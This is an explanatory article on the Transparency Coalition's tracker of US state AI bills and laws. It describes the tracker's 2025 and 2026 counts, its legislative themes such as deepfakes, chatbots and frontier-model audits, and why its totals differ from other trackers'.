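# The Transparency Coalition's tracker of US state AI legislation

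## What is the Transparency Coalition, and how does its tracker work?

The Transparency Coalition, also called Transparency Coalition.AI or TCAI, is a Seattle nonprofit that tracks artificial intelligence (AI) bills in US state legislatures. It publishes weekly updates while legislatures are in session, articles on individual bills and topics, and a report each autumn on the year's new laws. Together these publications make up its tracker, a running record of what the bills contain and the stage each has reached. The Coalition also campaigns for some of the bills it tracks.

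The Transparency Coalition (2025) counted 73 new AI laws in 27 states, out of nearly 600 bills, in its first annual report, released on 30 October 2025. To interpret such figures, readers need to know how a bill becomes law and the date the count ended.

### How a state bill becomes law

A bill becomes an introduced bill when a legislator files it. It then goes to a committee, which may hold a hearing, amend the text, approve it or take no action. Bills that would cost the state money often also go to an appropriations committee. If the committees approve the bill, the full chamber votes on it, and it then goes through much the same process in the other chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The bill then goes to the governor, and it becomes an enacted law if the governor signs it or, in most states, does nothing. If the governor vetoes it, legislators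 can override the veto, usually with a larger majority. On average, fewer than 15% of state bills are enacted, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws* by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation.

Legislative procedure varies by state. Nebraska has a single chamber, and its governor has five days to veto a bill before it becomes law automatically. In California, the appropriations committees hold many bills in a "suspense file" and decide them all on one day. The Transparency Coalition's *AI Legislative Update* of 23 May 2025 reported the state Senate's results. SB 468, on the security of personal data in AI systems, would not advance that year. SB 813, on private auditors for AI companies, became a "two-year bill" that would return in 2026. California then enacted it, as Bruce Barcott, the Coalition's editorial lead, reported in October 2026 in *These three states laid the foundation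 for third-party audits of frontier AI*. SB 813 would therefore be included in a count of laws from the two-year session but not in a count of California's 2025 laws.

Most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota meet only every second year, so 46 legislatures were due to open in 2026, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). Lawmakers can also file bills before a session opens. By 20 November 2026, Texas lawmakers had filed more than 30 AI bills for a session that opens on 12 January 2027, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026).

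Legislatures also close on different dates. Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 2, passed the state Senate on 14 May 2025 but died without a vote in the other chamber when the legislature reached its constitutional deadline at midnight on 4 June, as the Coalition's *AI Legislative Update* of 6 June recorded. Two weeks later, New York's legislature had adjourned after passing the RAISE Act, a bill on critical harm from AI, which was awaiting the governor's decision. California's AI bills were still in the middle of their hearings, according to the Coalition's *AI Legislative Update* of 20 June.

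A total means little without a date. On 21 January 2025, the Coalition's *Five ways states want to regulate AI in 2025* (2025) cited a count by the news service Pluribus News of more than 300 AI bills in 36 states. By late October, the Coalition's own count was nearly 600 bills in 45 states. The two counts came from different organizations, but nine more months of filing would have made the later figure higher anyway. The October report also leaves out any bill that a governor signed in November or December.

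### The organisation

Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, two technology executives, founded the Transparency Coalition. By 2024 they were working on legislation in California, and the Coalition's *Legislative update* of 10 February 2025 described that campaign as a success. They initially focused on a narrower issue than the tracker now covers. GeekWire's *Seattle tech leaders launch nonprofit to push for greater transparency in AI* reports that the group was formed to address the lack of oversight of training data, the material from which an AI model learns. A profile of Jaisimha by UW ECE, the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department, gives the same purpose.

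Eleveld, the chief executive, served five years as a US Navy submarine officer and later ran the directory company Whitepages. He led the spin-off of the company's business unit as Ekata, which Mastercard bought in 2021. Jaisimha has a doctorate in electrical engineering with a focus on AI, has founded or helped lead four start-ups, and worked at Microsoft, AOL and RealNetworks. These details come from the Transparency Coalition's *About us* page, which also lists a four-member board, Barcott as editorial lead, and several technical and policy advisers.

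The organisation has two legal arms. The Transparency Coalition itself is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity must keep lobbying to a limited part of its work and may not support or oppose candidates for office. Its stated job is research, publishing and public education, and the tracker is part of that work.

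The Coalition set up the Transparency Coalition Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation, to lobby on AI legislation. Donations to it are generally not tax-deductible, but it may lobby without limit for laws that serve its purpose, and it may take some part in elections as long as that is not its main activity. The Action Fund is legally separate from the charity, but Eleveld sits on both boards and Jaisimha sits on the Action Fund's, according to the Transparency Coalition's announcement of new directors.

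Less is public about the Transparency Coalition's funding. On its *Support us* page, it asks for tax-deductible donations by wire or post and gives an address for "significant gifts". Its *About us* page lists founders, directors and advisers but no funders. Federal law generally requires both kinds of organisation to file annual returns that anyone may inspect. Those returns include income and spending, but the public copies need not name donors, so they would not show who pays for the tracker.

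### What the tracker consists of

The tracker's most frequent publication is the "AI Legislative Update", which the Coalition posts on Fridays during the legislative season. The earliest post found in the weekly series is the *AI Legislative Update* of 2 May 2025, in which the Coalition announced that it would begin posting on Fridays. Before that, the Coalition posted irregular updates on bills it was backing. The February update covered 11 such bills in six states, and the Transparency Coalition's *Legislative update* (2025) of mid-April described the progress of bills "we're supporting". The Coalition says its tracking for the 2025 report began in January of that year, some months before the weekly posts. The weekly series continued into 2026, and AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) cites the issue of 3 April.

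Each update is organized by state, then by bill. An entry usually gives the bill's number and sponsor, a sentence or two on what it would do, and its latest step, often with the date of the next hearing. This is enough to tell whether a particular bill is still under consideration.

The Friday update lists only a small share of AI bills. The Coalition's *AI Legislative Update* of 27 June 2025 had entries for eight bills, six of them in California, though the Coalition counted nearly 600 across the country that year. Even the California entries were a selection, since legislators there had filed more than 30 AI bills by the spring, according to the Transparency Coalition's *in the news* (2025) page. The Coalition promises only "a variety of AI-related bills", so a bill's absence from a Friday post is not evidence that it has failed.

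Articles on single bills give more detail. Some explain a bill's text in plain language, such as one on New Mexico's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act, and others report a vote, signature or veto. The Coalition also groups bills by topic. In March 2025 it built a separate tracker for 11 bills in 10 states on AI companies' liability for harm. In another article, it tracked 38 bills in 18 states on deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely show a real person.

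The annual State AI Legislation Report is the only part that aims to be complete. The 29-page 2025 edition gives an overview of every law in the count, arranged by state, and analyzes the year's themes. In its release post, the Transparency Coalition (2025) called it a guide to "every new AI-related law enacted this year". A 2026 edition followed, and Barcott's article on auditors uses its data. The series probably began in 2025, since no 2024 edition has been found and the 2025 press release doesn't mention an earlier one.

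### The categories, and what counts as an AI bill

The press release for the 2025 report groups the new laws under four themes. It describes each by example and gives no formal definitions.

- **Deepfakes:** laws against AI-made likenesses used for financial fraud, theft of intellectual property or criminal harassment.
- **Chatbots:** laws that require safety protocols, and notices telling users that they are dealing with a machine.
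- **Healthcare:** laws meant to ensure that patients get care from human professionals, including limits on AI therapy.
- **Kids and screen addiction:** safeguards and guidelines for AI-enabled products aimed at children, a theme in which the Coalition sees worries about AI, social media and smartphones merging.

The themes overlap, so adding up the states under each one would count some states twice. Utah, for example, appears under chatbots and again under healthcare, for its rules on therapy chatbots, and one law may well account for both entries. The release also lists "other notable" laws outside these themes, including bans in Kansas and Oregon on foreign-developed AI on state computers, and an Arkansas law that gives users ownership of what an AI system produces from their prompts. Elsewhere, the Coalition sorts bills by breadth into "comprehensive" bills, which cover many aspects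 of AI and often set up a framework for regulating it, and "narrow" bills, which cover a single aspect such as disclosure.

None of these publications defines what makes a bill "AI-related", which matters most for borderline bills. In May 2025 the weekly updates followed Nebraska's LB 140, which restricts students' use of phones in schools, and a Vermont bill on addictive features in social media. Neither bill was specifically about AI, as the Coalition's *AI Legislative Update* of 30 May described them. Both fit the theme of children and screens, but a stricter count would leave them out. Readers can check each law that the report lists, but without a definition they can't check that the list is complete.

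### One bill followed through: Texas's TRAIGA

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, or TRAIGA, shows what each part of the tracker offers. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the Texas House, filed it as HB 1709 on 23 December 2024. The Coalition reported in its 10 February 2025 update that the bill was waiting for a first hearing. The technology industry and free-market groups objected strongly, and on 14 March Capriglione filed a much reduced version as HB 149.

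The Transparency Coalition's *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) compares the two versions of the bill provision by provision. The original ran to 43 pages and covered "high-risk" systems, those with a substantive role in decisions that affect people's lives. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by such systems, and organisations using them to assess their impact every year. The 31-page revision dropped all of these provisions. It required only government agencies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Its ban on systems that encourage suicide, violence or crime also covered companies, but applied only where someone had built or deployed the system with that intention, which the Coalition thought "very hard to prove".

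The Texas House passed the revised TRAIGA bill 146–3 on 23 April. The next day, the Transparency Coalition's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) reported the vote, summarized the bill and listed two amendments from the House floor. At one point it called the bill "SB 149", which would be a different bill in the Senate.

The Coalition then followed the bill in its Friday updates. The 2 May update covered a Senate committee hearing held the day before, including who was sponsoring the bill in the Senate and what witnesses had said. The *AI Legislative Update* of 9 May listed the bill as still in committee, with the session due to end on 2 June, and the 16 May update reported no action that week. These entries are dull, but readers could see from them that time was running short, with three weeks left in the session. The 23 May update reported that the bill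 had joined the Senate's Notice of Intent list, a step towards a floor vote. That entry was soon out of date, because the Senate passed the bill 31–0 late the same day.

The correction came on 27 May, in the Transparency Coalition's *Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act* (2025). The article noted late amendments exempting hospital districts and universities, and gave an expected starting date of 1 January 2026 instead of the March guide's 1 September 2025. It also prematurely described the Senate vote as "final approval". The House still had to vote on the Senate's amendments, and it accepted them on 30 May by 121 to 17, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025), an independent record of the bill's progress. The Coalition's update that day still said legislators had approved the bill on 23 May. These posts reported the earlier House vote, which had three votes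 against TRAIGA, but not the vote of 30 May.

According to LegiScan, Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June. The Transparency Coalition's *Historic moment* (2025) reported the signing on 23 June, the day Abbott announced it, and the Coalition's next weekly update gave the 23rd as the date of signature. The discrepancy would affect only a count that closed between the two dates.

By the October report, TRAIGA belonged among the 73 laws, in the section on Texas. The press release does not mention it, although the Coalition's own guide had called it the most-watched AI bill in America. As a comprehensive law, it fits none of the four themes, and it is not on the list of other notable laws either. It counts the same in the total as an Illinois law that requires community colleges to use human instructors. The total also doesn't show how much of the original bill had been removed by the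 time Abbott signed it; readers have to go back to the March guide for that.

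## What has the tracker found about the number and kinds of state AI laws?

The Coalition's firmest total is for 2025, when it counted 73 laws from nearly 600 bills, or a little over 12%. Of the 45 states where lawmakers filed AI bills, 18 had enacted none by late October. The most important law to miss the cut-off was New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December. *From Proposal to Passage* (2026), by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, includes it among the 2025 laws.

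This section does not include the Coalition's final 2026 counts of bills, laws and states, or the themes of its annual report for that year. Barcott's October article on auditors draws on the annual report but describes only the audit laws.

*AI Regulation News Today* (2026), a news brief from Tech Jack Solutions, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states so far in 2026, crediting the Coalition's update of 3 April. Without the original update, it is unclear whether the Coalition counted these bills itself or quoted another tracker, as it had quoted Pluribus News in January 2025. A quotation seems more likely, because going from nearly 600 bills in ten months to more than 1,500 in three would be a very steep rise, and MultiState, which defines AI bills broadly, had already counted about 1,200 for 2025. The two Coalition figures are therefore poor evidence of how fast the number of bills grew.

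According to a machine-written summary of what appears to be the Coalition's update of 27 March 2026, Washington's governor had signed four of five AI bills and Utah's governor eight of nine. A month later, the law firm Orrick's newsletter, *AI Law Center* (2026), reported that 13 states had enacted or substantially updated AI laws since its previous issue.

The Coalition's press release lists four themes for 2025, which don't include government use of AI or employment. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), government use accounted for 14.6% of the year's bills and employment for 9.6%.

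### Deepfakes

Fifteen states passed deepfake laws in 2025, more than passed laws on any other theme. By early 2025, the Coalition had counted at least 50 such laws enacted since 2019. Most of these laws apply to the person who makes or shares a fake, not to the company whose software produced it.

Pennsylvania's 2025 law addresses the kind of fraud that the Coalition's press release emphasizes. It makes it a crime to create or distribute a forged digital likeness of someone in order to defraud or injure, with heavier penalties if the aim is to steal money or property. Colorado's SB 288 extends existing crimes to AI-made intimate images and lets the person shown sue. The governor signed it on 2 June 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation*. Texas's SB 441 also applies to websites, which must take down an AI-made intimate image within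 72 hours of a request, MultiState reported.

Arkansas, Montana, Pennsylvania and Utah also passed laws on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or appearance), according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*. MultiState also found that most of the year's deepfake laws targeted sexual images. The Coalition's release doesn't mention sexual images, though its category of criminal harassment may be meant to include them. Someone who read only the release would get the wrong idea of what most deepfake laws do.

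### Chatbots

The Coalition says California, Maine, New York and Utah have 2025 laws requiring "safety protocols and disclosure notices", but only two of the four states require both.

California's SB 243 applies to operators of companion chatbots, which are built to hold a continuing, personal relationship with the user. Since 1 January 2026, operators have had to tell users they are talking to a machine whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish and follow a protocol for responding to talk of suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and the operator must take steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide and self-harm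 protocol and regular notices that the user is not talking to a human.

Maine's law requires only that a business clearly say a chatbot isn't human when it uses the chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is. Utah's HB 452 covers only mental health chatbots. Suppliers must disclose that the chatbot is a machine and may not sell users' identifiable health information. They don't have to adopt a safety policy, but those that file one with the state and follow it gain a legal defence against some claims. The law firm FKKS reports in *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation* that most of the 2025 chatbot laws require only disclosure.

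Companion chatbots became the most active subject of state AI regulation in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Washington's governor signed a chatbot bill in March (LexBlog, 2026). Oregon and Idaho followed around the start of April (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Proposed State AI Law Update*, 2026), and in mid-April Nebraska became the fourth state to do so that year (Troutman Pepper Locke, update of 20 April 2026).

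By September, twelve states had companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by three DLA Piper lawyers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), compares them. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Maine and Utah are not among the twelve, which suggests that the Coalition's chatbot theme covers more kinds of product than companion chatbots.

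The twelve laws commonly require providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, protect minors and have a plan for users in crisis. Lawmakers also targeted chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. But the laws differ in which products they cover and what they require of providers, so a company that complies in one state may break the law in another.

Both parties have passed companion chatbot laws. In 2025, only Democratic-led California and New York had enacted them. In the first half of 2026, Tech Policy Press counted companion chatbot "or similar" laws in six states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, and in eight where Republicans did.

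### Health care

Eight states acted on health care in 2025, by the Coalition's count, but their laws do several different things.

Illinois has the strictest of those the press release describes. Its HB 1806 bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. They may use it to keep notes and for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. Clients must consent in writing before a session is recorded or transcribed for an AI tool. The Coalition says Illinois "banned AI therapy outright", which is right about chatbots acting as therapists but leaves out the permitted uses.

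Utah's HB 452 regulates mental health chatbots but doesn't ban them. The Coalition's description of the law as setting "guardrails" for therapy chatbots is more accurate than MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026*, which groups Utah with Illinois and Nevada as states that prohibit AI from providing independent therapy.

Other health laws cover professional titles and insurance. California's AB 489, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 11 October 2025, bars AI developers and operators from using terms that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care. A 2025 Maryland law lets health insurers use AI to review care, but they must base decisions on the patient's own clinical circumstances.

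In 2026, Tennessee passed SB 1580, which bars AI systems from being presented as qualified mental health professionals. Tech Jack Solutions cites the Coalition's tracker for this law, and Troutman Pepper Locke's 6 April update also lists a Tennessee health law signed that week.

### Children's products

The fourth theme is the hardest to pin down. The press release counts five states but doesn't name them or their laws.

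Arkansas is a likely candidate. In spring 2025, the Coalition reported that its legislature had passed a state version of COPPA 2.0, a proposed update to federal law on children's online privacy. The law limits the personal data that online services may collect from children and teenagers, whether or not those services use AI. If the count includes laws like this, the release's phrase "AI-enabled products" describes them too narrowly.

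California's AB 1064, the LEAD for Kids Act, fits the Coalition's description best, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other specified dangers.

California legislators tried again in 2026 with AB 2023 and SB 1119. Both bills would require companion chatbot operators to verify users' ages and assess risks to children every year. They would also require independent audits, with the auditor reporting to the state's Attorney General. By the end of May, each bill had passed the chamber where it began, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), but neither had become law by 3 August.

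### Training data

California's AB 2013 is the clearest example of a training-data transparency law, the issue the Coalition's founders started with. Newsom signed it in September 2024, so it is not among the 73 laws counted for 2025. *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) lists AB 2013 with the signed laws on private companies' use of AI.

The law applies to anyone who develops or substantially modifies a generative AI system (one that produces text, images, audio or similar content) for public use in California, whether or not users pay. Since 1 January 2026, these developers have had to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022, and developers must post the information again before releasing a substantial change.

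The summary must cover twelve points, including:

- where the datasets came from or who owns them, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types;
- whether they include personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent;
- when the data was collected and when the developer first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

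Developers need to publish only a "high-level summary" of the data, not the data itself or a list of every work in it, and the law doesn't say how detailed the summary must be. It exempts systems whose only purpose is security or operating aircraft, and those built for national defence and available only to federal bodies. It sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

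xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged AB 2013 in federal court at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. In March 2026, the judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That kept the disclosure duty in force but did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

### Provenance data

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records where the file came from and whether AI made or changed it. According to the Coalition's 2025 press release, California will require "all smartphones and cameras" to embed provenance watermarks by 2028. The law is AB 853, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025.

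AB 853 covers only devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028, including phones, cameras and voice recorders. Manufacturers must make these devices embed hidden data in each recording by default, as far as technically feasible. The data identifies the manufacturer, the device, and the time the recording was made or altered. Manufacturers must also let users choose whether to include it.

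Other duties start sooner, in 2027, when large online platforms must begin checking files for provenance data that meets recognized technical standards and letting users see it. The data is of little use if a platform removes or hides it. AB 853 also amended an earlier California law, SB 942, which requires the makers of widely used generative AI systems to mark their output and offer a free tool for detecting it. Washington's governor signed a provenance bill in March 2026, along with the chatbot bill.

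### Liability and teaching

The press release similarly simplifies two of its "other notable" laws. One is California's AB 316, which it says prohibits defendants from claiming that AI "acted autonomously to cause harm". The law rules out that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, but defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

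The Illinois law on community colleges is also less strict than the release's phrase "human instructors, not AI systems" suggests. It bars colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction in place of a teacher, but teachers may still use AI in their courses.

### Audits of frontier models

The Coalition's themes for 2025 did not include laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The press release doesn't mention California's SB 53, although Newsom had signed it a month earlier. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in revenue, according to FKKS. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

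In 2026, the Coalition considered how outsiders might check what these companies report. Barcott's October article compares independent verification organisations (IVOs) to firms that audit companies' finances. An IVO would need access to a developer's internal systems to verify that the company follows its safety procedures and the law. The article presents new laws in three states as the basis for such audits, but only the Illinois law requires AI developers to undergo one.

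| Law | What it requires | Does it make AI developers undergo audits? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers must have an independent audit every year | Yes, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency must convene working groups to set standards and procedures for IVOs | No |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must join a state registry before they offer or conduct audits | No |
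| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission must study IVO licensing and recommend a bill | No |

Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to publish a safety framework, update it every year and report on new models before deploying them. The audits are the main addition to what California and New York already required, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents start-ups. Barcott's summary of the law doesn't mention that the audits begin in 2028 and apply only to large frontier developers, two limits described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Engine argues that smaller companies will still be affected, because many build products on the largest models.

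*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by 15 September 2026. The two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, are meant to work together. Barcott describes them as creating audit standards and a "state licensing process", which slightly overstates what each law does. SB 813 starts the work of writing standards, and AB 1405 creates a registry. A licence usually means that the state has tested an applicant's competence, while registration may involve much less. Still, AB 1405 bars anyone from conducting an AI audit without registering.

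Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend how a new or existing agency could license IVOs. The Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Until they pass one, auditors in Virginia need no state licence to check an AI company's safety practices.

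## Why do its counts differ from those of other trackers?

For 2025, the Coalition counted about half as many AI bills and half as many AI laws as MultiState, whose *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives 1,208 bills and 144 laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff, reported totals between those two. Its technology specialist, Chelsea Canada, put them at roughly 1,000 bills and 100 laws in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *With Congress Still MIA on AI, State Legislators Expand Their Efforts* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum tracked only 210 bills. It listed 20 as enacted, but nine of those were still awaiting a governor's decision.

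| Tracker | What it covers | Count ends | Bills | Laws | Enactment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Coalition | "AI-related" bills, with no published definition | Late October 2025 | Nearly 600 | 73 | About 12% |
| MultiState | Broad, including task forces, budget items, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition | End of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| NCSL | Broad, including elections, education, crime and studies | October 2025 | Roughly 1,000 | About 100 | 10% |
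| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI | September 2025 | 210 | 20, including nine awaiting a governor | 10% |

The highest bill count is almost six times the lowest, and the highest law count is seven times the lowest. The enactment rates (laws divided by bills) are much closer, between 9.5% and 12.2%.

Roughly one AI bill in ten therefore became law in 2025, however broadly a tracker defined AI legislation. That rate is not unusual for state bills. Similar rates don't mean that the trackers count the same bills, since two lists with no bill in common could have the same rate.

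The share of bills that become law also varies widely by subject. By late summer 2025, MultiState had counted 68 laws from 301 deepfake bills (23%), 13 from 64 bills on state governments' use of AI (20%), and 9 from 83 health care bills (11%). Fewer than 11% of all 1,080 bills had become law by then, so the share for bills on subjects other than deepfakes was below 7%.

The Future of Privacy Forum's rate is the least certain of the four, because its two numbers don't cover the same bills. It left laws solely about government use out of its list of 20, but about 24% of its 210 bills put no duty on industry, and most of those concerned government. Without that 24%, the rate would be 20 out of 160, or 12.5%. But some of the nine pending bills failed. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, and two other California bills, SB 7 and SB 11, are missing from MultiState's list of new laws with duties for private companies.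 If those two also failed, the rate would fall to about 11%.

### What counts as an AI bill

MultiState follows bills for hundreds of clients with different interests and describes its AI list as a combination of their perspectives. The list's 144 laws therefore include 27 that impose no duties, among them a Mississippi law on an AI study task force and a Connecticut law that allows testing of autonomous vehicles.

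A tracker that defines AI legislation broadly counts more bills. For example, CAID, which runs another tracker of state AI legislation, found 108 AI-related bills in Colorado since 2021, but AI was the main subject of only 38.

Other trackers deliberately leave subjects out. The Future of Privacy Forum excludes bills that change criminal law, bills on elections, housing, agriculture and public education, and bills that mention AI only in passing. It keeps bills on government use of AI if they are likely to affect companies that sell to the state. Troutman Pepper Locke leaves government use out of its updates, along with insurance, education, deepfakes and several other subjects.

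The Coalition's definition seems to fall between these extremes. Its 73 laws include laws on deepfake crimes and the Kansas and Oregon bans on foreign AI on state computers. A tracker of companies' legal duties would probably omit both.

The Coalition's figure of "nearly 600" is probably close to NCSL's count of private-sector bills only by coincidence. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that NCSL tracked 589 such bills in 2025, but the bans in Kansas and Oregon concern government computers, so the Coalition's count does not seem to be limited to the private sector. The number of private-sector bills also depends heavily on who sorts them. When the Future of Privacy Forum went through NCSL's list, it found only 295 bills that put duties on industry.

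### Which laws make up the gap

MultiState's total exceeds the Coalition's by 71 laws, and some arithmetic narrows down what they are. MultiState divides its 144 laws into four groups:

- 67 on deepfakes;
- 28 that impose duties on private companies developing or using AI;
- 27 that impose no duties;
- 22 that impose duties only on government.

The Coalition's press release describes seven of the 28 private-sector laws, including California's SB 243 and Illinois's HB 1806, so at most 21 of the 28 can be missing from the Coalition's list. At least 50 of the missing laws must therefore come from the other three groups.

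Deepfake laws probably account for much of the difference. MultiState had counted 68 of them by late summer, which nearly equals the Coalition's total for all subjects. MultiState later lowered its figure to 65 and then raised it to 67, but the Coalition can't have counted even 65, because its press release describes eleven laws on other subjects.

The two organisations' bill counts differ even more. The Transparency Coalition counted 38 bills on deepfake imagery in spring 2025, while MultiState had counted 301 deepfake bills by late summer. Bills filed in between and the Coalition's narrower focus on imagery would each explain some of this eightfold difference, but neither seems enough to explain all of it.

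In Illinois, the Coalition, MultiState and the Future of Privacy Forum all include HB 1806, the law on AI therapy. The Coalition also counts the law on community college teaching, which falls under the Forum's exclusion for public education. The law firm Steptoe's list is broader still and includes a safety-zone amendment to the state's vehicle code.

Texas shows a larger gap. The Forum lists two laws there: TRAIGA and SB 1188, which requires health practitioners to check information from AI before adding it to patients' records. MultiState's articles name six more:

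- SB 441, on removing sexual deepfakes from apps and websites;
- HB 581, on age checks for websites with tools that make sexual images;
- SB 815, which bars automated systems from making adverse decisions in reviews of medical care;
- HB 2818, which creates a division to help state agencies use AI;
- HB 3512, on AI training for state employees;
- SB 1964, on an inventory of the state's AI systems.

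The last three are absent because the Forum focuses on industry, and the first two may be absent because it excludes criminal law. The absence of SB 815 is harder to explain, since the Forum does count health bills. Some decisions require judgement even when a tracker publishes its rules.

The Coalition's press release lists no Texas laws and too few from other states to identify all 71 missing ones. The Coalition's full report lists laws by state, so looking up these six there would be a quick way to test how closely its definition matches MultiState's.

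### Companion bills and closing dates

In New York and several other states, lawmakers often file the same proposal in both chambers, as a pair of companion bills. MultiState counts a New York pair as two bills when lawmakers introduce it but as one law if it passes. This raises MultiState's bill count and lowers its enactment rate.

The Coalition doesn't say how it treats companion bills. If all of MultiState's 1,208 bills came in pairs and each pair were counted once, the Coalition's total would be 604, close to its actual figure. But only some states use companion bills, and MultiState has already combined New York's pairs in its count of laws. Companion bills may explain part of the difference in bill counts, but little of the difference in law counts.

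Closing dates don't explain much of the difference either. MultiState had counted 136 laws by 21 November 2025 and added only eight more by the end of the year, including the RAISE Act. The Coalition's count closed about a month before MultiState's November count, too short a time to account for most of the 71 laws.

The number of states is stronger evidence that the definitions differ. The Coalition found new laws in 27 states by late October 2025. New York University's Center on Technology Policy had already found them in 39 by 1 July, as its director, Scott Babwah Brennen, reported in Tech Policy Press. The Center counted 159 AI laws in 46 states for the full year. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives roughly 100 laws in 38 states.

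MultiState's own counts also differ slightly. Its tracker page gives 145 laws for 2025, while its annual review gives 144. Its November list also included two Virginia laws from 2024 because the state's legislative session covered both years.

### Did the number of bills really rise in 2026?

Tech Jack Solutions credits the Coalition with a 2026 count of more than 1,500 bills by 3 April, two and a half times the Coalition's total for 2025. Most of this increase seems to come from counting a broader range of bills, though the number of bills probably rose too.

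By 20 March 2026, NCSL had already counted just over 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, DC, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank. NCSL counted 1,033 in all of 2025. Its March count was still only about half the figure credited to the Coalition two weeks later. In 2025, NCSL had counted far more bills than the Coalition, so the Coalition must since have adopted a much broader definition or quoted a tracker that already used one.

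Engine gave the same numbers of bills and states in August 2026. A running count would have changed by then, so people were probably repeating an old total.

Some of the bills may also be left over from 2025. According to MultiState, 23 of the 44 states entering the second year of a session in 2026 let unfinished bills carry over. A tracker that includes these bills in its 2026 total counts them again. Early in the session, IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported them separately, with at least 240 new bills on top of many held over from 2025.

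New York University's Center counted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Its separate count of data-centre laws rose from 27 to 28. These figures are the best evidence on the trend because they compare one organisation's counts at the same point in both years.

The number of states with new AI laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen suggests that federal efforts to stop state AI laws may have contributed. The legislative calendar must also have contributed, since Texas and three other states had no regular session in 2026. Texas alone passed at least 11 AI laws in 2025, according to figures in the University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026). That nearly equals the total decline of 12 laws.

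The second half of the year could still change the comparison. In 2025, the Center's total rose by 38 laws after 1 July. In 2026, Newsom had until 30 September to act on California's bills. MultiState reported that California lawmakers had considered 96 AI bills and passed fewer than half. Its weekly summaries up to 20 November don't include a national total for the year.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, announced its own 2026 report on 1 December. Jones (2026) says in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that nearly every state in session introduced AI legislation, but gives no number of bills or laws.

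A large rise in bills does not always bring a similar rise in laws. Between 2024 and 2025, MultiState's count of bills nearly doubled, from 634 to 1,208, while its count of laws rose by 45%, from 99 to 144. The share of bills that became law fell from 16% to 12%.

### How the trackers sort bills by subject

The University of Florida researchers found that public-sector governance was the largest group in 2025, with 223 bills, or about 20% of the total. Consumer protection came next with 113, followed by transparency and labelling with 91, child safety with 72, and biometrics and deepfakes with 64.

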